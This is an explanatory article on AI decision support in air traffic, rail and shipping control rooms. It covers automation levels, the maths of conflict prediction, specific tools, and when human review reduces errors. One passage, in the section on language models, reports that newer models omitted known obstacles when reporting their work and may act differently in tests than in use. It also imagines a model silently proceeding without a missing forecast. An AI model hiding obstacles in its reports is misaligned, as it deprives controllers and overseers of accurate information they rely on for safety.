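# AI as supervised decision support in transport operations

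## What it means for a person to keep the final say

Staff in transport control rooms direct traffic over a wide area, such as aircraft in a region's airspace, trains on a network, ships approaching a port or vehicles on a motorway. They have used computers for decades to follow that traffic and to sound alarms. Newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data. This software can predict a delay or a conflict and recommend a specific action, which a person may accept, change or reject. A system counts as decision support as long as it informs or recommends and does not carry out the decision itself.

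The human supervisor is the person, whatever their job title, who reviews the system's recommendations and has authority over them. This person normally has final authority, which is the formal right to decide regardless of what the system recommends. An employer can grant that right with one line in a procedure, but whether the person can use it depends on the job, how much of the work the machine does, and how much time is left to act.

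### Who decides what, and how far ahead

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart by telling pilots which heading, height or speed to fly. Each controller handles a block of airspace called a sector or, in an airport tower, the runways and taxiways. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that sectors range from a few cubic miles around the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude.

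Traffic managers work further ahead than controllers and do not separate individual aircraft. They balance traffic against capacity across an airspace, for instance by holding flights on the ground or sending a stream of aircraft around a storm. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) divides air traffic work into strategic planning, from years to months before a flight, pre-tactical work, from days to hours before it, and tactical work while the aircraft is flying. The paper also points out that an airspace's capacity is limited mainly by how much traffic its controllers can monitor on the day. Balancing traffic against capacity therefore largely means keeping traffic within what the controllers can monitor.

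Airline dispatchers plan a flight's route and fuel in the hours before departure, follow the flight until it lands and, under United States rules, share legal responsibility for it with the captain. Railway signallers set the routes and signals for trains over the next few minutes, and they or colleagues in the same room rearrange the timetable when trains run late. Vessel traffic operators watch ships on radar and by transponder, warn them of each other and organise their passage through narrow channels. The ship's master keeps command, so much of what the operator issues is itself advice. A loaded tanker needs a long distance to stop or turn, so a warning has to come early to be useful.

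### Four functions a machine can take over

A machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest, so "automation" is too coarse a word for what happens in these rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. The model has four functions, which correspond to four stages in how people process information.

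Two aircraft on converging courses can illustrate all four functions. Information acquisition means sensing and recording data, here each aircraft's position, height and speed from radar and transponder signals. Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data, here that the two aircraft will pass too close in six minutes. Decision-making means choosing one action among several, such as turning the eastbound aircraft ten degrees to the right. Action implementation means carrying out the choice, here by sending the instruction to the pilot. A designer can automate each function a little or a lot, independently of the other three.

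Decision support covers the first three functions but not the last. It may do the first two almost entirely, since no controller works out positions from raw radar echoes, and in the third it may go as far as naming a single best action. Engineers have long used a ten-step scale to grade that third function more finely. The computer lists every option at step two, offers a shortlist at step three, and suggests one option at step four. At step five it carries out its suggestion once the person approves. At step six it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at step ten it acts alone and ignores the person.

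Support in the strict sense ends after the fourth step. The move from the fifth step to the sixth arguably matters more, because if a distracted supervisor fails to respond, the machine does nothing at step five but goes ahead at step six.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. A controller who used to search the display for conflicts and now reviews a list of them can make different mistakes.

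### Where support ends on the European scales

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its classification on the four functions. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, sorts AI systems by what they do and how much authority the person keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. EASA (2026), a more recent summary for a conference of aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision. The scheme is non-binding guidance and is still changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a version for comment that extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent.

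| EASA level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person | Decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Not applicable | No, background processing |
| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information | Full | Yes |
| 1B | Helps a person choose an action | Full | Yes, the upper limit |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the person's direction | Full | No |
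| 2B | Decides and acts automatically, under supervision | Partial | No |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person can step in after an alert | Limited | No |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | No |

Decision support ends at Level 1B. The person has "full" authority at both Level 1B and Level 2A, so a reader cannot tell from the phrase "full authority" whether a system only advises. At Level 2A, it means the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action, as with an automatic landing that the pilot can break off at any moment.

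The line between Levels 1 and 2 is also less sharp than it appears in the table. According to EASA, the key difference is that the person carries out every action at Level 1, while the system can carry out actions at Level 2. A system that automatically carries out a person's choice therefore belongs at Level 2A. But a note in the same document allows some automatic execution at Level 1, so a system that leaves every choice to the person can belong to either level.

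SESAR is the European research programme for modernising air traffic management. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* describes four levels of automation by the air traffic controller's role in each. The enhanced decision-maker (level 1) makes every decision, using the automation's overview of feasible options. The director (level 2) receives one optimal solution, evaluates it, improves it where necessary and has the final say. The supervisor (level 3) decides which aircraft or situations to hand over to the automation, watches how it handles them and can override it. The safeguarder (level 4) oversees a system that works by itself until it detects that it may be leaving the conditions it was designed for, then suggests returning to a lower level.

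Here, decision support covers roles up to and including the director. SESAR's "supervisor" has already handed over some decisions and so falls outside it, although the ordinary sense of "human supervisor" also covers the first two roles. SESAR's level numbers also differ from EASA's. The safeguarder at SESAR's level 4 has roughly the authority that EASA describes at Level 3A.

The person decides both as an enhanced decision-maker and as a director, but the tasks differ. An enhanced decision-maker compares a set of options, while a director checks a single proposal for faults. Some designers avoid the single proposal for that reason. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool in an electricity transmission control room, which presents evidence for and against a range of possible actions so that operators neither rely on it too heavily nor dismiss it.

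SESAR's planners regard advice as a stage on the way to higher levels of automation. They expect European air traffic management to work at level 0 in 2030, with machine learning introduced gradually, and at level 2 in 2035. By 2045 they want level 4 for certain phases of flight.

A single tool can span several levels. Suppose a controller's workstation displays predicted flight paths, suggests headings that would resolve a conflict, and automatically tells departing aircraft which radio frequency to use next. The display is Level 1A, the suggested heading 1B and the automatic message 2A. EASA labels the whole system with its highest level, here 2A, however the controller is using it. That suits a certifying authority, which needs to know the most a system can do, but the label is a poor guide to what the person is doing at a given moment. *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, an article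 on classifying automation in practice, describes how a SESAR project dealt with this problem by considering different levels of automation within each of the four functions.

Tools can also move up the scale over time. At London's Heathrow Airport, the British air navigation provider NATS has tested Aimee, a system that watches aircraft through panoramic cameras and transcribes radio calls. It flags possible conflicts and leaves the decision to the controller, which puts it at about Level 1A. Scientific American reports that Aimee might someday make such decisions itself, which would change the controller's job even if the cameras and screens stayed the same.

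### Planning tools and minute-by-minute tools

The levels describe who does what, but not how serious a mistake would be or how much time there is to correct it. Tools in the same building can differ widely in both. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) lists the services of a typical area control centre, which include balancing demand and capacity, detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft, and "safety nets" such as the short-term conflict alert, a last warning that two aircraft are about to come too close.

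Demand and capacity balancing is a planning task that can begin up to seven days ahead, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues note, so people have ample time to review what the software recommends. If the software overestimates tomorrow's traffic and recommends holding forty flights on the ground, passengers wait, but a traffic manager can release the flights when better information arrives.

A conflict alert can leave people little time to act. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Scientific American reports that warnings appeared on the tower's screens at least 20 seconds before the collision and that the controllers tried to notify both aircraft. In that time, the controllers had to see the warnings, understand them and speak to the pilots, who had to hear the message and change course.

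How far ahead a tool plans is only a rough sign of the danger, so it also helps to ask whether anything else would stop a wrong recommendation from causing an accident. A planning error that lets too many flights through sends more aircraft into a sector than its controller can watch, which creates a safety problem for that controller. Software that reorders delayed trains may plan only minutes ahead, but its bad recommendations usually just cause delays, because on most main lines a separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any route that would bring two trains into conflict.

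### The claim, and the three abilities it depends on

The common position in transport operations is that AI should advise and people should decide. This lets people act on things the software has no data on, such as a hesitant voice on the radio. It also keeps responsibility where it is now, since EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unaffected. Others expect the case for a human decision to weaken, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking aims for automation that handles situations at least as well without a person as with one.

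Both sides can agree that giving a person final authority on paper is little evidence that they can exercise it. EASA told the aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A supervisor reviewing recommendations needs three abilities for the role to be realistic.

The supervisor has to be able to anticipate the recommendation. A controller who sees two aircraft converging and expects the tool to turn the eastbound one will pause at once if it proposes to turn the other. To anticipate the recommendation, the controller needs a view of the traffic and some experience of how the tool usually solves such problems, but does not need to know how the software calculates. EASA says that operational staff need explanations from the AI partly to help them anticipate its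 behaviour.

The supervisor also has to notice when a recommendation is wrong or missing. If the tool recommends a right turn just after the pilot has reported a thunderstorm on that side, the controller can easily see the error, having heard a report that the software didn't receive. But if the error is in the tool's wind forecast and the controller's display uses the same forecast, the display won't reveal it. Controllers who are used to relying on the tool may also check less carefully, even when they have the information to catch an error. "If you start depending on automation, you lower your guard," the airline pilot and instructor Shem Malmquist told Scientific American.

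Finally, the supervisor has to correct the error in time. The condition is simple arithmetic:

time to notice + time to find an alternative + time to carry it out < time remaining

Suppose a controller takes 60 seconds to realise that a proposed turn is wrong, 30 to work out a better one, and 20 to pass it to the pilot and hear it read back, and the aircraft takes another 30 to respond. These figures are invented but plausible, and they add up to 140 seconds. The override works if the aircraft will be too close to another in three minutes, but it comes too late if they will be too close in two, even though the controller has the same authority and skill in both cases.

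A supervisor can have one of these abilities without the others. A traffic manager usually has hours to correct a plan but may never find out that it was wrong. If forty flights wait on the ground and the sector stays quiet, the plan may have prevented an overload or been unnecessary. A controller tends to have the opposite problem. A bad turn shows on the display within a minute or so, but by then much of the time to correct it has gone.

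## How data becomes a recommendation

An air traffic controller may see a single line on the screen, such as "turn B ten degrees left". To produce this line, the software has merged several data sources, predicted each aircraft's path, estimated the risk, searched for remedies and ranked them. Each step discards information, some of which would have helped the controller anticipate the recommendation or notice that it is wrong.

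An invented example shows where the losses occur. All distances are in nautical miles. Two aircraft fly at the same height, each at 8 miles a minute. Aircraft A starts at (0, 0) on a map and flies east. Aircraft B starts 40 miles east and 44 miles south of A, at (40, −44), and flies north. Their paths cross at (40, 0), which A reaches after 5 minutes and B after 5.5.

### Merging the data

The two positions are less exact than they look, because the software assembles them from radar, transponder signals and flight plans that arrive at different moments. Suppose B's last position is six seconds old and the software treats it as current. B has flown another 0.8 miles in that time, enough to throw off the predicted gap between the aircraft by more than half a mile. Unless the display marks old data, B's symbol looks the same to the controller as one showing a current position.

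*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes this step in a tool that DB InfraGO, Germany's rail infrastructure operator, is piloting. The tool advises train dispatchers, who coordinate traffic over a corridor or network and pass instructions to signallers. It collects the track layout, closed sections, the timetable, the trains' reported positions and the routes already set by the interlocking. It then takes a snapshot of this data and limits it to one area and one period.

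The snapshot leaves out conflicts where two journeys need the same vehicle or the same staff, partly because the tool lacks the data. The tool could therefore recommend holding a train whose driver has to take out another train twenty minutes later. A train dispatcher who knows about this gap can check for such conflicts, but the recommendation doesn't show them.

### Predicting the closest approach

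The simplest prediction extends each aircraft's present course in a straight line. Let r be B's position relative to A, and v its velocity relative to A:

r = (40, −44) − (0, 0) = (40, −44)

v = (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8)

After t minutes the aircraft are |r + vt| apart. The square of that distance is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|², which is smallest when its rate of change, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², equals zero. Therefore:

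t = −(r·v)/|v|² = −(−320 − 352)/(64 + 64) = 672/128 = 5.25 minutes

At that moment B's position relative to A is (40 − 42, −44 + 42) = (−2, −2), so the aircraft are √8, or about 2.8, miles apart. Aircraft en route at the same height must stay at least 5 miles apart. The controller's deadline is therefore 4 minutes 53 seconds, when the gap falls below 5 miles, some 20 seconds before the closest approach.

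*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) uses the same formula in a route-finding algorithm for controllers. It makes the usual simplifying assumptions of one height, constant speed, instant turns and no error in the predicted paths. A controller can check a straight-line prediction by eye and may know why it will fail, for instance because B's pilot has just asked to descend.

Learned predictions are hard for a controller to check. The European project ORCI trained models on traffic data to predict the spacing between consecutive arrivals at Lisbon and Barcelona. *Enhancing final approach management with AI*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, gives an average error of about 0.4 miles, which controllers called a good starting point. A controller can't redo the calculation mentally, and a low average can hide a few large errors.

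### Turning a distance into a risk

The 2.8 miles is only a best estimate. Suppose the error in it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2.6 miles. Count the gap as positive if B passes behind A and negative if B passes ahead. The aircraft breach the minimum if the true value lies anywhere between −5 and +5:

P = Φ((5 − 2.83)/2.6) − Φ((−5 − 2.83)/2.6) ≈ 0.798 − 0.001 ≈ 0.80

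Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The chance of a breach is about 80%.

The error normally grows with the look-ahead time because small differences in wind or speed add up. In the table, it grows in proportion to that time, by about half a mile per minute, a rate chosen for convenience rather than measured. The last column shows a second pair of aircraft, whose predicted gap of 8 miles would be safe if the prediction were exact.

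| Look-ahead time | Assumed standard deviation | Chance of a breach, predicted gap 2.8 miles | Chance of a breach, predicted gap 8 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 minutes | 1.3 miles | 95% | 1% |
| 5.25 minutes | 2.6 miles | 80% | 12% |
| 10.5 minutes | 5.2 miles | 60% | 28% |
| 21 minutes | 10.4 miles | 36% | 28% |

The two pairs are easy to tell apart at 2.6 minutes but hard to tell apart at 21 minutes. A tool that raises an alert above 50% would flag the first pair at 10.5 minutes but not at 21, although the predicted gap is the same. A lower threshold would catch that pair earlier but raise more alerts about aircraft that would have passed safely. A plain alert also doesn't distinguish 55% from 99%, so the controller can't judge whether to act now or wait a minute for a better prediction.

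Railways face a similar limit. According to Zieger and Richta, looking 20 minutes ahead is often enough to resolve conflicts between trains, since too much can change after that. Single-track lines with widely spaced passing places sometimes require looking further ahead.

Traffic managers need forecasts of controller overload as well as of conflicts. In *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023), Pang, Hu and colleagues asked retired controllers to work simulated approaches to Phoenix and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from the traffic pattern. Both traffic density and how close the aircraft came to each other helped the prediction, so a traffic manager who only counts aircraft won't always anticipate the forecast.

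Pang and colleagues also used conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible ratings instead of a single one. A traffic manager can see a possible overload in a forecast of "4, 5 or 6" that would not show in a plain "5". Even the full set reflects how hard the work felt to those controllers, and another controller might rate the same traffic differently.

### Searching by rule and by geometry

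If B turns ten degrees left at once, the predicted gap between A and B widens from 2.8 to 8.0 miles. If B turns ten degrees right, the gap shrinks to 2.4 miles, because B then passes just ahead of A instead of behind it. If A turns ten degrees left, the gap is again 8.0 miles. Since the two left turns give the same separation, which one the software recommends depends on how it searches.

The software might follow a written rule to turn whichever aircraft reaches the crossing second, so that it passes behind the other. Here, B arrives second, so the software would recommend turning it left. A controller who knows the rule can almost always predict the recommendation, and will notice at once if the software recommends anything else.

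Predictable advice can still be wrong. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that rule-based systems generally assume a standard manoeuvre is safe in a familiar situation, without simulating far enough ahead to check. B's left turn may lead it towards a third aircraft, and a controller who expected the turn could easily accept it without checking for other traffic.

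Solution space path planning, the algorithm by Zou and colleagues, searches the map for safe routes. It marks the grid points that the aircraft could fly to next from its current position, leaving out any that would cause too much delay, need too sharp a turn, or bring it within 5 miles of another aircraft. It then repeats the process from the most promising point until it reaches the exit. The most promising point is the one with the lowest total f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the flight time to that point and h(n) is the time a direct flight from there to the exit would take.

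Zou and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated Dutch sector with 2 to 20 aircraft, all at the same height, using 100 random scenarios for each number of aircraft. On a 5-mile grid, the version that uses the closest-approach formula found a conflict-free path for 99.7% of aircraft. A faster version, which treats other aircraft as blocked zones on the map, succeeded for 98.5% and took as little as 3.7 milliseconds on average, fast enough for a controller to try alternatives on the screen.

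A display can show the blocked zones, so a controller can see which routes are impossible and roughly where the path has to go. The exact path is harder to guess because it can have up to five turning points. Limiting it to one would make it easier to follow, but far fewer aircraft found a path in heavy traffic under that limit. The result also depends on the order of planning, because the algorithm treats the paths it has already planned as fixed and routes later aircraft around them. Controllers are expected to understand this algorithm better than others, but Zou and colleagues did not test this.

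A larger problem is that "conflict-free" doesn't account for prediction error. When the algorithm minimises delay alone, its paths can run close to the 5-mile minimum. With the error assumed earlier, a path that should pass at exactly 5 miles has about a 50% chance of a breach. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the minimum, as controllers already do. In this example, a buffer of about 4.3 miles would cut the chance to 5%. A controller who sees only the path can't tell whether the software used a buffer or how large it was.

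### Simulating each remedy before recommending it

Kent and colleagues' Future Capabilities Agent, Mallard, combines rules with simulation. They designed it for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, with a spare lane 3.5 miles to either side of the centre line. There are far fewer lanes and heights to choose from than possible headings.

Every few seconds, Mallard simulates the traffic up to an hour ahead. It varies the wind and the pilots' response times, and checks what would happen if aircraft lost radio contact and flew on for 15 minutes without new instructions. It takes the earliest conflict first and classifies it by whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, how their headings relate, and which is faster. Four vertical cases, three heading cases and three speed cases make 36 classes. Each class has its own ranked list of remedies. For two aircraft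 meeting head-on, for example, the preferred remedies are a lane change or a change of height.

Mallard applies the first remedy and simulates the whole sector again. If the remedy creates a new conflict, it tries to solve that one, applying up to three remedies in a row before going back to the next option on the list. It accepts the first complete plan that passes every check, even if a later one would have been shorter. If no plan passes, it moves both aircraft to unoccupied heights and alerts the controller.

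In a simple conflict, a controller who has learned the lists can probably guess the recommendation. In a busy sector, Mallard may recommend the third remedy after rejecting two that looked fine to the controller. The first might have failed in a strong wind and the second only in the radio-failure check. The recommendation may well be right, but it looks odd to the controller, who can't see why the first two were rejected.

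Mallard keeps a history of its search, which controllers can replay in training. The proposed display for live work leaves the reasoning out by default to avoid overloading controllers. They can ask for it, but reading it takes time they may need for an override.

The evidence for Mallard is still limited. Kent and colleagues took UK controllers through example cases, and the controllers found the logic broadly familiar. In early simulations, Mallard resolved a small set of simple conflicts. Instructors have yet to carry out the full assessment under Project Bluebird, a British research programme on AI in air traffic control. The checks also depend on the simulator, so if its wind data are wrong, every candidate is tested against the wrong wind.

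### Reinforcement learning, and a railway that chose otherwise

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and is gradually adjusted to choose actions that score well. A designer might subtract one point for each minute of delay and a thousand each time two aircraft come too close. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that turns a traffic situation directly into an action, so there is no list of remedies for a controller to learn. People can learn how the policy tends to act by watching it, but those patterns may not hold in situations unlike the training.

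Kent and colleagues also write that some of these programs in air traffic control make a stream of tiny changes to heading or speed, which would be impractical to read out over the radio. A recent technique combines these changes into single instructions. Developers also often simplify the simulated airspace to make training work, so good results in simulation may not carry over to a real sector.

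Train delays are easy to score, which makes rail an obvious application for reinforcement learning. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe research on rescheduling and rerouting trains in a simulator called Flatland, using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn together. Zieger and Richta mention that the regional train operator DB Regio is testing reinforcement learning on a traffic simulation. If each train has its own learned policy, whether it waits at a junction depends on what the other trains do, so a person would have to predict several policies at once to anticipate a single instruction.

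DB InfraGO chose mathematical optimisation over a learned policy for its own tool. DB InfraGO must treat all train companies equally, and Zieger and Richta argue that a machine-learning solution is hard to explain and hard to prove optimal. The tool looks for the plan with the least total delay at passenger stops, taking train priorities into account. It also calculates a limit that no plan could beat, and the gap between the plan and that limit is the most the plan could be improved. Machine learning only supplies starting points that help the optimiser finish sooner.

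This gives DB InfraGO something to show a train company that complains. It doesn't make the recommendation much easier to predict, because the optimiser evaluates every train in the area together, so the best plan may hold a train that seems unrelated to the conflict.

### Ranking, showing and recording

When several remedies would work, the software needs a measure of which is best. Zou and colleagues propose one that balances delay against separation:

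cost = w × (delay / maximum delay) + (1 − w) × (minimum separation / actual separation)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software recommends the option with the lowest cost. Suppose one turn leaves a gap of 5 miles and adds 10 seconds of delay, while a wider turn leaves 8 miles and adds 30 seconds, with a maximum delay of 300 seconds. At w = 0.9 the costs are 0.13 and 0.15, so the software recommends the tighter turn. At w = 0.5 they are 0.52 and 0.36, so it recommends the wider one. A controller who sees only the recommendation doesn't know the weight, or whether another option had a similar cost.

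Some preferences are left out of the formula. Kent and colleagues note that controllers like tidy headings and standard traffic flows, which are difficult to express as a cost. An optimiser can therefore produce a path that meets every constraint but looks erratic to the person who has to approve it.

The German railway tool limits its optimiser to 60 seconds and uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible plan. Unless the display also reports failed runs, an empty window could mean either that there is no conflict or that the optimiser ran out of time. Trains keep moving during the calculation, so the tool adjusts the plan to their latest positions before showing it.

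The recommendation lists the trains, the place and the time left to act. It appears in a separate window, so the train dispatcher has to find the same trains in the main control system, judge the proposal and then telephone the signaller. According to Zieger and Richta, some recommendations go unused because of this, especially when there are many conflicts at once. DB InfraGO most wants the tool to help in those situations.

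DB InfraGO plans to move the recommendations into the main control system, where the train dispatcher and then the signaller can each accept or reject them. The two will need to talk only if they disagree. This saves time in a busy period, but a phone call also gives the signaller a chance to mention something that the train dispatcher doesn't know and that isn't in the software's data.

For now, train dispatchers can answer a recommendation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The votes are anonymous, which may encourage honest answers but makes it hard to ask anyone what they meant. A thumbs down could mean that the plan was unsafe, that it came too late or that the dispatcher had already done it. Zieger and Richta report positive and critical feedback from the pilot, which covers six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. They give no acceptance rate and no figures for delays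 saved.

Kent and colleagues propose a fuller record for Mallard, in which controllers who disagree give the remedy they would have preferred. Developers could then see whether the list of options was in the wrong order or missing one.

### When a language model writes the advice

A general language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. In this chain, it can either choose the action itself or put into words an action that other software has chosen. If the model chooses the action, its recommendation may not be based on a calculated gap or a list of alternatives, and an instruction such as "Turn B left ten degrees" would read the same whether or not anything had calculated the closest approach.

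*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine models in the controller's role. The researchers compared the models' instructions with a human controller's using ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. The best result was 0.31. That score alone is weak evidence about safety, since a correct instruction in different words would also score badly.

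When the researchers gave the models a sample transcript, answers from eight of the nine sounded more like the controller's, but an automated judge did not rate them any higher. Human reviewers checked 180 answers and largely agreed with the judge. The transcript apparently changed the style of the answers without improving their substance.

A language model's errors are harder to notice because it can give a wrong instruction in perfect radio phrasing, whereas a poor geometric search may produce a strange zigzag that puts the controller on guard. The researchers recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages, to screen recordings or to support training. Their August 2026 test predates the latest models, and it doesn't establish how well a model would do if separate software calculated the conflicts for it.

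The second arrangement, in which the model only words the advice, avoids some of this but can lose information again. In the constructed example, it might write, "Turn B left ten degrees to pass safely behind A." The turn is reasonable, but the sentence leaves out the remaining 12% chance of a breach, the equally good option of turning A, and the fact that B's position was six seconds old.

OpenAI found that the two general models it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, though they performed similarly on most alignment tests. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from the models' system card, a report on safety tests.

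In a control room, a wind forecast might fail to arrive. If the model carried on without it and didn't mention the problem, its advice would look normal. OpenAI's tests don't show how often that would happen, and its *How we measure alignment* cautions that models may behave differently in tests and in real use. A safer design would have ordinary software check each data source and show its age and status next to the advice, so that the controller learns about a missing forecast even if the model doesn't mention it.

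## Theory: when human review reduces errors and when it does not

Showing the age and status of each data source helps only if the supervisor looks at the display and can work out a better action. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to make supervisors worse at both.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations, which are rare and usually hard to handle.

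The operator then gets less practice at the tasks that may need a person. Someone who has only monitored a plant for a long time may control it like a beginner, overshooting the target and then correcting. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual.

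The operator has to watch a system that is nearly always right. Citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

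Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the output. A company installs a computer to make decisions faster than a person can and to take more factors into account. The operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, Bainbridge considered judging its decisions "an impossible task". Better automation may therefore call for better-trained people, and operators who rarely step in may need the most training.

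Bainbridge was writing mainly about plants and flight decks where the machine acts by itself, so the argument applies only partly to decision support. An air traffic controller who passes every instruction to the pilot is busy with traffic all day, so the half-hour limit on attention matters less. A controller may also know things that the software doesn't, such as a pilot's report of a storm. But the loss of practice in deciding still applies. According to Bainbridge, people who follow advice get no practice in thinking, and they react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves.

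Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too.

### Out of the loop

A person who has only been supervising an automated system performs worse when they take over than someone who has been doing the work throughout. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

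Part of the loss happens within minutes. Operators who are controlling a process keep an up-to-date mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and plans than of raw readings. Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build this picture. A controller who has accepted the last twenty recommended headings may know where every aircraft is, but not which heights the plan reserves for later arrivals. If the tool then recommends something odd, the controller has to reconstruct the plan before improving on the recommendation.

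The loss of skill takes years. Bainbridge described a concern that operators who had learned by manual control were relying on skills their successors would never acquire. Controllers who trained without a tool may therefore do well in its first trials, and those results could overstate how well controllers will catch its errors in twenty years.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should also use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient. By that standard, a route with one turn can be better advice than a slightly faster route with five.

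### Counting the errors

A small model shows how large these effects have to be before review stops helping. It has four rates:

- w is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong.
- d is the share of those errors that the supervisor catches.
- r is the share of good recommendations that the supervisor wrongly rejects.
- h is the share of the supervisor's own decisions, made after an override, that are wrong.

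joint error rate = w(1 − d) + [wd + (1 − w)r]h

The first term covers the wrong recommendations that the supervisor does not catch. The square brackets contain all overrides, justified or not, and h is the share of those overrides that have a bad outcome.

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 20 wrong (w = 2%). The supervisor catches 12 of these (d = 60%) and misses 8, but also rejects 49 of the 980 good ones (r = 5%). Of the resulting 61 overrides, 20% (h), or 12.2 on average, lead to a wrong decision. Adding the 8 missed errors gives a total of 20.2, compared with 20 for the system alone, so review does not reduce errors in this case.

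If the supervisor is wrong only 5% of the time when deciding alone, the 61 overrides produce about 3 errors and the total falls to about 11. The acceptance rate is 94% in both cases, so it can't be used to judge whether the review is worth having.

Review reduces errors when the joint rate is below w, which works out as:

h < wd / [wd + (1 − w)r]

The right-hand side is the share of overrides that were justified, here 12 out of 61, or 19.7%. A supervisor whose own error rate is above this share makes the results worse.

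| Case | w | d | r | h | Errors missed, per 1,000 | Errors after an override | Total | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 60% | 5% | 20% | 8.0 | 12.2 | 20.2 | 20 |
| Supervisor decides better alone | 2% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 8.0 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 20 |
| Supervisor is more suspicious | 2% | 80% | 15% | 20% | 4.0 | 32.6 | 36.6 | 20 |
| Supervisor is less suspicious | 2% | 40% | 1.6% | 20% | 12.0 | 4.7 | 16.7 | 20 |
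| System is ten times better | 0.2% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2 |

The two rows on suspicion come from signal detection theory, which distinguishes people's ability to tell good advice from bad and their readiness to reject advice. In both rows, the ability stays roughly the same and only the readiness to reject changes. Urging this supervisor to be more critical would halve the number of missed errors but nearly double the total number of errors.

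In the model, the lack of practice that Bainbridge describes removes the whole benefit of review if it raises h from 5% to 20%. In the last row, the skilled supervisor who nearly halved the original system's errors increases the errors of a better one, because almost every override replaces good advice.

### Where the model fails

The model weights all errors equally. In a control room, a missed conflict is far worse than a detour, so review can be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors, as long as the errors it adds are mild.

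It also assumes that a supervisor who rejects good advice may still choose well. That is reasonable when there are several good options, since a controller may do just as well by turning aircraft A instead of aircraft B. It is wrong for yes-or-no advice, such as whether an alert is genuine, because rejecting a correct answer is always an error and rejecting a wrong answer always corrects it. The joint error rate is then w(1 − d) + (1 − w)r, or 57 errors per thousand with the starting figures.

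Another assumption is that h stays the same whether or not the system was wrong, but people and software may find the same cases hard. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analysed this problem for software that helps specialists find signs of cancer on breast X-rays. If the specialist and the software examine the image separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how much those rates rise and fall together from case to case.

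Suppose a specialist and a software tool each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same cancer 1% of the time. But if half the cancers are easy to detect and half are hard, and each misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, both miss the same cancer 1.6% of the time. If the cancers that are hard for the software are easy for the specialist, and vice versa, the figure drops to 0.4%. A less accurate tool can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if it catches what people tend to miss. A controller and a tool that use the same wind forecast are likely to make the same mistakes.

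The catch rate d probably falls as errors become rarer and people stop looking for them. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers were far more common in a trial of their X-ray tool than in real screening, where they appear in less than 1% of cases, and that this may have changed how the specialists behaved. A simulator study in which every fifth recommendation is wrong has the same weakness.

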